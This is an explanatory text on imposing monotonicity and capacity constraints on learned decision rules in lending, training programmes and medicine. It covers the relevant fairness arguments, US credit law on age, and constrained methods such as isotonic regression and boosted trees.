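# Monotonicity and capacity constraints on learned decision rules

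## Decision rules and the two kinds of limit

A learned decision rule is a procedure, derived from past data, for accepting or refusing people using what an organisation has recorded about them. Banks use such rules to grant loans, employment agencies to fill training courses, and cities to allocate scarce housing. The organisation often wants to limit the rule before any data come in. A bank may insist that a longer history of repaid debts never counts against an applicant, which is a monotonicity limit. A training programme may have only 500 places, which is a capacity limit. Both limits narrow the set of rules from which the designer picks the best, but they restrict different things and require different information to check.

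### From features to a decision

A person's features are the recorded facts about them, such as income, age and months out of work. Write x for one person's features and X for those of someone drawn at random from the population. Past records usually also include a label, which is what the organisation wants to know in advance, such as whether a borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm uses many pairs of features and labels to produce a function f that gives every x a number, called the score. The organisation turns scores into decisions by accepting everyone at or above a cut-off and refusing the rest.

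The decision rule, π(x), covers every step from features to decision and equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. If the rule involves a lottery, π(x) is the probability of acceptance. Economists tend to call the rule a "policy", and *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably.

The acceptance set contains all the feature values that lead to a yes. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, call it the prediction set and put the cut-off at zero. They point out that the score affects decisions only through this set. Suppose applicants with one, two and three years in a job score −1, 0.8 and 0.3. The first is refused and the other two are accepted, so longer service never leads to a worse decision, even though the score falls between the second year and the third.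 If the cut-off rises to 0.5, however, the applicant with three years is refused while the one with two years is still accepted. A designer who expects the cut-off to move therefore has reason to limit the score itself as well as today's decisions.

### Predicting an outcome and estimating a benefit

A lender asks whether this person will default. That is a prediction problem, and old loan files contain answers to learn from. An employment agency asks whether training will raise this person's earnings, which is harder, because the question involves two outcomes: earnings with training, Y(1), and earnings without it, Y(0). The benefit for people with features x is the average difference between them,

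τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so no file has a column of benefits in it. To estimate τ, the agency needs data in which trained and untrained people with the same features are otherwise comparable, and in which people of every kind had some chance of either treatment. A randomised trial secures both by design. Ordinary records may not, for instance if caseworkers sent the applicants who seemed keenest.

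Welfare is the total or average outcome under a rule. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) expresses the average outcome under a rule π as E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)]. The first term is the average outcome if nobody got the training. It is the same for every rule, so comparing rules only requires comparing E[π(X)τ(X)]. With no limits, the best rule accepts everyone whose benefit is positive.

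Choosing who gets a treatment can be framed as a weighted classification problem. Each person in a randomised trial is labelled with the treatment they received if their outcome was good (above zero), and with the opposite treatment if it was bad. Each person's weight is the size of their outcome divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Kitagawa and colleagues show that the rule with the smallest weighted count of wrong labels also has the highest welfare. Methods for limiting a classifier can therefore carry over to rules that assign treatments.

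Many organisations predict who would fare worst without help and accept those people, when ideally they would estimate how much each person would benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of a questionnaire that many American cities adopted to rank homeless people by vulnerability. Predicting who will return to homelessness is a different task from estimating whom a given kind of housing would help most. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that putting the neediest first can be right on its own terms, but want the choice made openly.

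Ranking people by risk or need often gives a different order from ranking them by how much they would gain. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five randomised trials, including a job programme, a class-size experiment and grants to very poor families in India. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in gains unexplained. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied cash transfers to poor households in rural Kenya. They split the eligible households in half twice, once by predicted need and once by predicted gain. Without the money, the neediest half would have consumed 45% less per head than the half predicted to gain most, but the transfers raised consumption by 64% more in the half predicted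 to gain most.

However, Sharma and Wilder also found that the features and data in most of their trials were not sufficient to estimate individual benefits well, so an agency that ranks people by estimated benefit may be ranking them partly by noise.

### A running example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a training programme. They fall into four equal groups, numbered 1 to 4 by level of need, with 4 the neediest. The agency has an estimate of the benefit per person in each group, and we assume these estimates are correct.

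| Need level | Applicants | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 2 |
| 2 | 250 | 5 |
| 3 | 250 | 3 |
| 4 | 250 | 6 |

Everyone gains, so an agency with unlimited room would accept all 1,000. But it may have only 500 places, and its policy may require that a needier person never have a lower chance of a place than a less needy one. The benefit in the table dips at level 3, so filling the places purely by benefit would mean taking levels 4 and 2 and passing over level 3, which would violate that policy.

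### Monotonicity

Single out one input, z, and let x now stand for all the others. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, use the standard definition: the score is monotone in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every d above 0, and for every x and z.

Increasing z must never lower the score. For an input that must never count in a person's favour, the inequality is reversed. The condition on decisions is the same, with π in place of f. In the running example, need is the only input, so the condition is π(1) ≤ π(2) ≤ π(3) ≤ π(4). Accepting or refusing each of the four groups as a whole gives 16 possible rules, and only five satisfy the condition: those that accept nobody, level 4 only, levels 3 and 4, levels 2 to 4, or everybody.

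The definition holds x fixed, so it compares a person's record with the same record changed in one respect. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. At an LSAT score of 15, the network rated a student with a grade average of 2.7 above one with 3.5, which violates monotonicity. Two evaluations of the function are enough to detect this violation.

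With several monotone inputs, the designer needs a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. An input x′ ranks at or above x if it is at least as high on every monotone input and identical on all the others. In the form Kitagawa and colleagues give, an acceptance set respects the order if, whenever it contains x, it also contains everything that ranks above x. A student with grades of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 15 is not comparable to one with 3.0 and 20, so a rule may accept either one without the other. A student with 3.5 and 20 ranks above both, so a rule that accepts either of them must accept that student too. If every combination of values is a possible input, it is enough to check that the rule respects the order when one input changes at a time, because raising the inputs in turn leads from x to x′.

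The best rule overall may violate monotonicity. Kitagawa and colleagues give a minimal example with a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, where the most accurate rule accepts 0 and 2 and refuses 1. A monotonicity constraint excludes this rule, so the designer has to look for the best rule among those still allowed.

Statisticians worked with monotonicity constraints long before anyone applied them to loan decisions. Wang and Gupta trace this work back to Richard Barlow and colleagues' 1972 work on order-restricted statistics, the study of estimates that must rise or fall in a known order. Methods for monotone classification followed, with decision trees by 1992 and neural networks by 1993. Analysts usually imposed the order to stabilize a noisy estimate with something they already knew. Wang and Gupta argue for also imposing it because people think it is right. The formula is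 the same in both cases, but data that contradict the order undermine only the first justification.

### Capacity

A capacity limit caps the share of people the rule accepts:

E[π(X)] ≤ κ.

The left side is the average probability of acceptance over the population. With 500 places for 1,000 applicants, κ is 0.5, and since the four groups are equal in size, the limit becomes π(1) + π(2) + π(3) + π(4) ≤ 2. When some people cost more to accept than others, the limit is a budget, E[π(X)c(X)] ≤ C, where c(x) is the cost of accepting someone with features x and C is the money available per member of the population. Cerulli considers an agency whose least skilled clients need longer and more expensive courses, so two rules that accept the same number of people can cost very different amounts. Cerulli also studies programmes that have an upper limit but must also reach a minimum share of the population.

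A quota forces a planner to coordinate decisions across the whole population, because a place given to one person is unavailable to anyone else. Without a quota, the planner can decide separately for each kind of person by checking whether the estimated effect is positive, as Sunada and Izumi (2025) explain in *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules under Capacity Constraints*.

This side of the subject comes from economics, where the literature on choosing treatments from data usually starts with Charles Manski's 2004 work. Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008), in *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, studied how to assign treatment when a budget limits the fraction of people a programme can treat. They used a randomised experiment on subsidies for anti-malaria bed nets in western Kenya. Allocating the subsidies by wealth, presence of children and possession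 of a bank account raised subsidy use by about 9 percentage points over allocation by wealth alone, and by 17 points over random allocation. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, then allowed for ethical, legal or political limits on the form of the rule as well as a cap on the number of people treated.

### Per-person limits and population limits

Monotonicity depends only on the function, so one can in principle check it without any data, although the check may take a lot of computation for a large model. Whether the function meets a capacity constraint also depends on the people it is applied to.

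The rule that accepts need levels 3 and 4 is monotone and exactly fills the 500 places. The next year, another 1,000 people apply: 100 at level 1, 200 at level 2, 300 at level 3 and 400 at level 4. The same rule is still monotone, but it now accepts 700 people, which is 200 over capacity.

A designer seldom knows the future applicants exactly, and Kitagawa and Tetenov note that a rule estimated from a sample is then not guaranteed to meet the cap. Even if the designer knows the population exactly, a particular batch of applicants can exceed the cap, because E[π(X)] is an average. If a rule accepts exactly half the population, the number accepted from a random batch of 1,000 applicants will exceed 500 nearly half the time and will typically differ from 500 by about 16. On budgets, Sun (2021) observes in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* that some eligible people never take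 up a programme and that those who do may cost very different amounts, so the agency has to estimate whether a rule is affordable as well as how much good it does.

The best monotone rule can depend on who applies, even though whether a rule is monotone does not. Suppose a treatment benefits each less needy person by 4 units and harms each needier person by 2 units. A monotone rule cannot accept the first group and refuse the second. With 100 people in each group, the best monotone rule accepts everyone, for a total gain of 200 units. With 100 less needy and 300 needier people, accepting everyone loses 200 units, and the best monotone rule accepts nobody. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out more generally that when a constraint excludes the best rule overall, the best allowed rule for the population in the data is generally not the best allowed rule for the population the agency will serve.

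Two common fairness criteria limit how a rule behaves across a population. Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, such as men and women. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among qualified people. Neither can be checked from the function alone, because both depend on how features are distributed within each group, and equal opportunity also depends on who is qualified. Neither criterion can replace monotonicity. Wang and Gupta describe a national agency that must fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones on average. The agency can meet that target nationally and still favour richer schools in some states. If state and wealth were the only inputs, a monotone rule would prevent this in every state, but it could miss the national target if most of the poorer schools were in states where the agency funds few schools.

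## Deciding which inputs may count in only one direction

A credit file can hold dozens of inputs, and a designer usually constrains only a few. In *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, Cole and Williamson (2019) constrained seven of the 58 attributes in the records of 1,000 German credit applicants. For example, more savings or a better credit history could only help an applicant, while a larger loan or a longer repayment period could only hurt. They chose these directions by intuition, but a designer who has to defend a rule to applicants or a regulator needs a reason for each one.

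### Facts and duties

Sometimes the designer knows which direction a relation runs. For example, someone five months behind on a credit card bill is a worse risk than someone two months behind. This kind of reason justifies a constraint only if evidence from outside the training data supports the direction for the people and outcome the rule applies to. If plenty of sound data then contradict that direction, the designer was wrong and should drop the constraint.

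A duty not to penalise good conduct works differently. Cole and Williamson say a person has "score resentment" if the rule gives a better result to someone who differs only in having a worse record. One of their examples is a loan applicant rejected for asking to borrow less. One test is whether the organisation would be willing to tell a refused applicant that a worse record would have got them in. The answer depends on the decision as well as the input. Cole and Williamson mention years in the current job as something a designer might not want to pass judgement on, yet in the German credit data they let longer employment count only in an applicant's favour.

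The third reason is a duty to favour the worse off. Wang and Gupta point to the American transplant system, which gives sicker patients a higher score, and to schools in poor areas that apply for grants. The designer should check that acceptance helps the person, because a loan that a poor applicant cannot repay does not help them. This duty can also conflict with another of Cole and Williamson's conditions. They keep protected attributes such as race and gender out of the model so that nobody can say the same record would have done better in a different demographic group. If wealth counted as a protected attribute, a rule that favours poorer applicants would break that condition. The designer has to decide whether an attribute marks a disadvantage that the rule should offset or a trait that it should ignore.

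Wang and Gupta call these duties deontological, meaning that they restrict how a rule may treat each person, regardless of the aggregate results. Statistical parity and equal opportunity are consequentialist, because they judge a rule by its average results for groups. The main argument for adding deontological duties is that a rule can produce acceptable averages while treating individuals absurdly. If men and women had the same distribution of heights, a sports team could accept every man above the median height and every woman below it. The team would accept half of each sex, satisfying statistical parity exactly, but at any height it would accept everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Wang and Gupta also argue that laypeople find monotonicity easy to understand. They propose it as an addition to group fairness goals and do not claim that it can replace them.

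### The age rule in American credit law

The law can set an input's direction, whatever the designer thinks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US statute against discrimination in lending. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may use age as a predictor in a statistically sound credit scoring system as long as an elderly applicant's age is "not assigned a negative factor or value". The official commentary requires a lender that assigns points by age band to give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points as the most favoured younger band.

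The age rule is weaker than monotonicity in age. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30, 30 points to those aged 30 to 44, and 20 points to those aged 45 to 61. Applicants aged 62 or older must then get at least 30 points. The rule allows the drop from 30 points to 20 in middle age, whereas a monotonicity constraint would forbid it. A lender can comply by giving the oldest band at least as many points as every younger band, whatever the order of the younger bands.

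The rule also depends on how the lender makes decisions. A loan officer who judges applications case by case may consider age only to assess something else, such as whether retirement income will cover the repayments. According to the commentary, a lender that has a separate scorecard for a narrow band of older applicants is still scoring age. With limited exceptions, lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, so they usually cannot put such an attribute into the model and constrain it to favour a disadvantaged group.

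A major revision of Regulation B in 2026 left the age rule unchanged. On 22 April the CFPB issued amendments that removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful for its discriminatory results even if they were unintended. That test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The summary of the year's changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists none concerning age, and the age rule's wording is the same today as in GPO (2014), an older official printing.

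The amendments took effect on 21 July, and two lawsuits now challenge them. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor explains that fair-housing and lending groups filed one in Washington in May without asking the court to suspend the changes during the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the other, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on 29 October.

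### How learned models break these norms

A model can get the direction of an input's effect wrong when it has too few examples. Wang and Gupta used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, but only 122 of the training examples were people three or more months behind on a bill. They fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input. Without a constraint, it predicted that people five or six months behind were less likely to default than people two or three months behind, because the curve had fitted noise in those few cases. More data or a constraint can fix this kind of error.

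More data do not help if the labels are biased. Wang and Gupta illustrate this with a hypothetical model that predicts how highly reviewers will rate a CV. If reviewers mark older candidates down, the model learns to penalise long experience. This penalty will improve the model's score on a test set rated by the same reviewers, so a constraint that prevents it may appear to reduce accuracy.

Even accurate labels can produce a reversal if an input means different things for different people. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. Most applicants with a 2.7 would then be that university's students, some of them excellent, so a 2.7 could predict better results than a 3.0 from elsewhere.

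The best-known case of a reversal comes from medicine, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

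The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, whose weight on asthma they could change by hand. When Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets, asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

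This is confounding, because the treatment that patients received affected both who got better and what the model learned. The hospital needs to know what would happen without admission, Y(0), but for patients with asthma the records mostly show what happened with intensive care. Asthma can therefore raise the risk even though the recorded deaths suggest the opposite. A constraint that lets asthma only raise the predicted risk would stop the model from treating it as an advantage. In a simple additive model, however, the fitted effect would typically be zero, the allowed value closest to the negative effect in the data. The model would then treat patients with asthma as average, although their risk without hospital care is much higher. Correcting this requires an estimate of the effect's size from medical knowledge or better data.

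The problem continued after the 1990s. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital system, spanning about three decades. In the most recent set, the risk of death rises with creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, up to about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. The fall coincides with heavier use of a form of dialysis. They conclude that the sickest patients look safer because doctors treat them more aggressively.

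Pursuing a group fairness goal can also cause a reversal. Cole and Williamson simulated an admissions problem with a fixed number of places, in which higher test scores always meant better prospects and most of the very high scorers belonged to the majority group. A model trained only to pick the best candidates gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. When they added a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, the ratio fell to 1.13, but everyone with a score between 0.9 and 4.0 had a lower chance of acceptance than someone with exactly 0.9. A model with both the penalty and a monotonicity constraint lowered the ratio to 1.11 without this reversal, by making acceptance less certain for the top scorers and giving people with lower scores some chance.

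### What the constraint leaves open

Under a monotone rule, a national school-funding agency can fall far short of its target of funding poorer schools at least as often as richer ones. Suppose the agency works in two states, with 90% of the poorer schools in state A and 90% of the richer ones in state B.

| | Funded in A | Funded in B | Funded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer schools | 30% | 80% | 35% |
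| Richer schools | 20% | 70% | 65% |

The overall rate for poorer schools is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%, and for richer schools it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 70% = 65%. Poorer schools do better in each state but much worse nationally, a reversal called Simpson's paradox.

Wang and Gupta's Lemma 1 puts a limit on how bad this can get. Let k be the group that the rule must favour, here poorer schools, and j the other group. Suppose the score f is never negative, that f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k) for every x, and that no combination of the other inputs x is more than C times as common in group j as in group k:

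p(x | j) ≤ C · p(x | k) for every x.

Then the average score in group j is at most C times the average score in group k. The proof takes three lines:

E[f | j] = Σ f(x, j) p(x | j)

≤ Σ f(x, k) p(x | j)

≤ C · Σ f(x, k) p(x | k) = C · E[f | k].

The first inequality uses monotonicity, and the second uses the limit C on how much more common any x can be. For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.

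In the example, x is the state and f is the chance of funding. State B has 90% of the richer schools and 10% of the poorer ones, so C is 9. If richer schools had the poorer schools' rates in each state, 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 80% = 75% of them would get funding, which is above their actual 65%, as the first inequality requires. The final bound is 9 × 35% = 315%, which is useless here because no rate can exceed 100%. But C cannot be smaller in general. An agency that funded every school in B and none in A would also satisfy monotonicity while funding 90% of richer schools and 10% of poorer ones, a ratio of exactly 9.

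The lemma is most useful when the two groups have similar distributions of the other inputs. If the distributions are identical, C is 1 and the favoured group's average can't be lower than the other group's. Adding inputs can raise C but never lower it, because the ratio for a broad category is a weighted average of the ratios for the narrower categories inside it. The guarantee therefore tends to be weaker for a rule with many inputs.

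Wang and Gupta prove in Lemma 2 that imposing monotonicity cannot increase the average gap between neighbouring groups, where a gap is positive when the less favoured group scores higher. The result holds when any score f on a finite set of inputs is replaced with the closest monotone score, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. When the gaps are added up, the middle groups cancel out, leaving the lowest group's score minus the highest group's. For every x, the closest monotone score never raises the lowest group's score or lowers the highest group's, so this difference cannot increase.

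With more than two groups, a gap that involves a middle group can still grow. Suppose one type of applicant scores 3, 1 and 0.5 at three rising levels of poverty, and all other applicants score 0. The closest monotone score is 1.5 at every level. If this type makes up 90% of the middle level and 10% of the poorest, the gap between those two levels rises from 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 to 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.2, the same figures as in Wang and Gupta's own counterexample. The lemma also covers only adjustments to an existing score, not a model trained under the constraint from the start, which may be a different function.

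Wang and Gupta measured the effect of such training on data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The data cover 619,327 projects at schools grouped into four poverty levels. The model predicted which projects the site would class as "exciting", a label that depends partly on whether donors fully funded them. Under the constraints, a project's score could never fall because its school was poorer or because it reached more pupils. The table shows the largest gap between a less poor group's rate and a poorer group's lower rate.

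| Inputs | Fairness criterion | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Statistical parity | 0.00704 | 0.00017 |
| 28 | Statistical parity | 0.00751 | 0.00261 |
| 2 | Equal opportunity | 0.00707 | 0.00037 |
| 28 | Equal opportunity | 0.00397 | 0.00331 |

The constraint removed 98% of the parity violation with two inputs and 65% with 28. With 28 inputs, it reduced the equal opportunity violation by only about 17%. Wang and Gupta think the weaker results with more inputs reflect larger density ratios, which fits Lemma 1. All the gaps were under one percentage point to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a constraint would help much where groups are far apart.

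### Objections

A constraint that holds everything else fixed may describe a change that no person could go through, since nobody gains a year of work experience without also getting a year older. One reply is that the constraint only compares two records and doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed. An organisation can still use it to promise a refused applicant that less experience would not have helped. But that promise is of little use if the data never contain both records. Cole and Williamson note that two applicants in the German credit data are comparable only if they match on 51 other attributes.

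It is better to constrain all the inputs that move together, so that a rise in several at once cannot lower the score. If experience can only raise the score but age is unconstrained, a candidate who waits a year and gains a year of both may still score lower.

Unconstrained inputs cause a wider problem because they can carry the same information as a constrained one. Suppose a lender gives applicants aged 62 or older 30 extra points and takes 40 points off anyone whose income comes from a pension. The age input complies with the age rule, but most retired applicants still lose a net 10 points. Regulation B prevents this by separately barring lenders from discounting income because it comes from a pension. Without the effects test, however, the regulation no longer covers neutral inputs in general. Its commentary now covers them only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic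 and someone designed or applied them with that intention.

Wang and Gupta accept this objection and say that the method is fully effective only if the designer finds and constrains every relevant input. That is hard in practice. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining changes the curves for correlated inputs. Their pneumonia data also record wheezing, so a model that cannot treat asthma as protective might shift part of the false benefit to wheezing. Removing every correlated input is rarely a good solution, since many also carry legitimate information. The designer can reduce the problem but should still measure the results for each group.

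The true relation may also not be monotone. If the constraint was based on a supposed fact, this objection is decisive, although changing the input may solve the problem. Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death rises when blood sodium goes above or below the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L. No single direction is right for sodium itself, but a designer could use the distance from the healthy range, or one input for each side. In the same records, the risk falls again above about 150 mEq/L, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to treatment, so a reversal needs investigation before a designer treats it as evidence against a constraint.

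If the reason for the constraint was a duty, a genuine reversal does not refute the duty, but it does show what is lost by following it. An employer may find that highly qualified recruits leave sooner and still decide not to reject people for being too qualified. Wang and Gupta would accept some loss of accuracy to follow such a duty, and the loss was usually small in their experiments. When an organisation allocates help, following the duty may mean that people benefit less, so the organisation should know how much less before it commits itself.

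### A procedure for choosing inputs and directions

1. Write down the outcome the decision depends on and compare it with the label in the data. If the label reflects treatment that staff had already chosen, as in the pneumonia records, look for inputs that influenced the choice.

2. Go through the inputs one at a time and give each a direction only if there is a fact, a duty or a law behind it. Leave the rest free. For data on the risk of reoffending, Cole and Williamson let earlier convictions only raise the prediction but left age unconstrained.

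3. Check whether the law allows the input at all, and exactly which comparisons it restricts. It may require less than full monotonicity, like the American age rule.

4. Choose a scale on which the direction holds throughout, such as distance from a healthy range.

5. Train a model without constraints and look for places where it goes against the chosen directions. Count the people there. If there are only a few, noise is a likely explanation and the constraint can stay. If there are many, check the labels and past treatment. When the reversal turns out to be real, drop a constraint that rested on a fact; for one that rests on a duty, estimate the cost and let whoever is responsible for the policy decide.

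6. List the inputs that tend to move with each constrained one. Constrain them too, remove them, or record why they should stay free. Then retrain and check whether the unwanted effect has moved to another input.

7. Compare acceptance rates between groups on data that the model has not seen. If the gaps are unacceptable, add a separate limit on them and train with both limits in place, because a parity penalty alone can bring back the reversals that the constraint was meant to prevent.

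## Building monotonicity into trees, additive models and lattices

After a designer chooses which inputs may move the output in only one direction, training has to enforce those choices. Penalizing violations makes them rarer but does not rule them out, as Tan (2026) points out in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. The methods in this section restrict the function itself, which guarantees monotonicity in those inputs for every possible record, including records unlike any in the data.

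### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the non-falling sequence that is closest to the data. Sort the observed values y₁, …, yₙ by the constrained input and give each a weight wᵢ, such as the number of people behind it. The method then chooses m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₙ to minimise

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ)².

The usual algorithm is called pool-adjacent-violators. Busing (2022), in *Monotone Regression*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues. In the running example, the benefits at the four need levels are 2, 5, 3 and 6, with equal weights:

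1. Start with 2. The next value, 5, is higher, so both stay.
2. The third value, 3, is lower than 5. Replace both with their average, 4.
3. Check the new value against the one before it. Since 2 is below 4, nothing else changes.
4. The last value, 6, is above 4, so it stays.

The result is 2, 4, 4, 6. Levels 2 and 3 now have the same score, so no cut-off can accept level 2 and refuse level 3. If level 2 had three times as many applicants as level 3, the pooled value would be (3 × 5 + 3) / 4 = 4.5.

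The check in step 3 is necessary because pooling can create a new violation earlier in the sequence. Busing's example is the sequence 8, 4, 8, 2, 2, 0, 8. The algorithm first averages 8 and 4 to get 6. It then averages the next 8 and 2 to get 5, which is below 6, so it pools the first four values. By the end, the first six values are all 4.

On sorted data, a good implementation of the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of values. To score an input between two observed values, the designer can draw a straight line between the fitted points or use the lower one, and both keep the function monotone. In *Isotone Optimization in R*, De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009) extend the algorithm to other convex losses.

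Isotonic regression is much harder with several inputs, because many pairs of records are then not comparable. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, say its running time generally grows with the fourth power of the number of records, so doubling the data multiplies the time by 16. The constraint also has less effect, and if no two records are comparable, isotonic regression returns the original labels, noise included. It is a good choice for a single ordered input or for correcting an existing score.

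### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their credit history is longer than five years. Everyone in the same final group, called a leaf, gets the same value. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. If all the trees are monotone in an input, in the same direction, their sum is too.

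Boosted trees with monotonicity constraints are the obvious starting point for tables with many numeric inputs that interact. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark on credit default, uses the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all support these constraints. The user only has to mark each input as increasing (1), decreasing (−1) or free (0).

The source code in XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h* shows how the basic method works:

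1. For each possible split, calculate the value that each branch would get. With squared error and no regularisation, this is the average of the remaining errors in that branch.
2. If the split is on a constrained input and the two values are in the wrong order, set its gain to minus infinity, so that the algorithm never chooses it.
3. After an allowed split on a constrained input, take the midpoint of the two values. Under an increasing constraint, the midpoint becomes a ceiling for everything further down the lower branch and a floor for everything further down the upper branch.
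4. Pass these bounds on through every later split, whichever input it uses. If a leaf's value falls outside its bounds, move it to the nearest one.

Without steps 3 and 4, later splits could undo the order. The lower branch might split again and produce a leaf that scores higher than a leaf in the upper branch.

Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) show in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* that the bounds are stricter than necessary. Their example can be adapted to a lender whose score must never fall as an applicant's credit history gets longer, but may rise or fall with household size. The table gives the share of past borrowers who repaid.

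| Credit history | Small household | Large household | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 (60 people) | 0.7 (30 people) | 0.3 |
| Long | 0.5 (60 people) | 0.8 (30 people) | 0.6 |

Suppose the first split is on credit history. The values 0.3 and 0.6 are in the right order, and the split reduces the total squared error by 180 × 0.15² = 4.05. The midpoint, 0.45, becomes the upper bound for short histories and the lower bound for long ones. The long-history branch then splits by household size into 0.5 and 0.8, both above the lower bound. But when the short-history branch splits the same way, large households get 0.45 instead of 0.7. A value of 0.7 would have satisfied the constraint, since large households with long histories score 0.8, so the basic method distorts the fit even though the data are already monotone.

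Auguste and colleagues proposed two looser methods, which LightGBM offers as "intermediate" and "advanced". The intermediate method uses the actual values in the opposite branch instead of the midpoint. The ceiling for short histories starts at 0.6 and drops to 0.5 when the long-history branch splits, because 0.5 is then the lowest value on that side. The algorithm therefore has to update the bounds of other branches after a split. The advanced method keeps separate bounds for different parts of a leaf, so it compares large households only with large households.

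| Method | Ceiling for short history, large household | Value the leaf gets |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.8 | 0.7 |

LightGBM still uses the basic method by default, although its *Parameters* page warns that this method "over-constrains the predictions". The intermediate method is almost as fast. Auguste and colleagues estimated that the advanced method took up to twice as long in the worst cases.

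The order of the splits also matters. If the lender's tree split on household size first, even the basic method would fit all four groups exactly. Auguste and colleagues therefore added a penalty that reduces the gain from splits on constrained inputs, most strongly near the top of the tree. At a setting of 2, the penalty multiplies the gain by zero at the first two levels, 0.5 at the third and 0.75 at the fourth. If the setting is too high for the depth of the tree, the tree may never use the constrained inputs.

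They tested the methods on 48,842 American census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their best combination reduced the loss by up to 1% compared with the basic method early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the model was near its best. Later trees can evidently make up for much of what a strict early tree misses, so the choice of method probably matters most for models with few trees.

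XGBoost's faster training modes consider only a limited number of split points, and the constraint may rule out all of them, leaving the tree shallower than it should be. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* page suggests raising `max_bin`, which controls the number of split points.

LightGBM's monotonicity guarantee does not hold when `linear_tree` is switched on. This option gives each leaf a linear model instead of a single value. LightGBM applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the linear models, so within a leaf the score can decrease even when a feature that should only raise it increases.

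Once an input passes its last split point in an ordinary tree, further increases leave the prediction flat rather than reversing it. In Tan's simulations of risk scores, tree models that used a few summary features stopped distinguishing between cases when exposures rose above the range in the training data. A lender that expects exposures above that range may prefer a function that keeps rising.

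### Additive models

An additive model, with its one curve per input, has the form

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_D(x_D).

In an additive model, changing one input changes the value of only that input's curve, so the score is monotone in an input exactly when that input's curve is monotone. A common choice is a piecewise-linear curve, made of straight lines between fixed input values called knots. Such a curve never decreases if its values at the knots are in nondecreasing order, which requires K − 1 inequalities for K knots.

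Training adjusts the knot values in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. If a step puts some values out of order, the algorithm projects them, replacing them with the closest set of values that is in order. This projection is isotonic regression again. For example, if a step leaves four knots at 2, 5, 3 and 6, the projection resets them to 2, 4, 4 and 6, and the next step starts from there.

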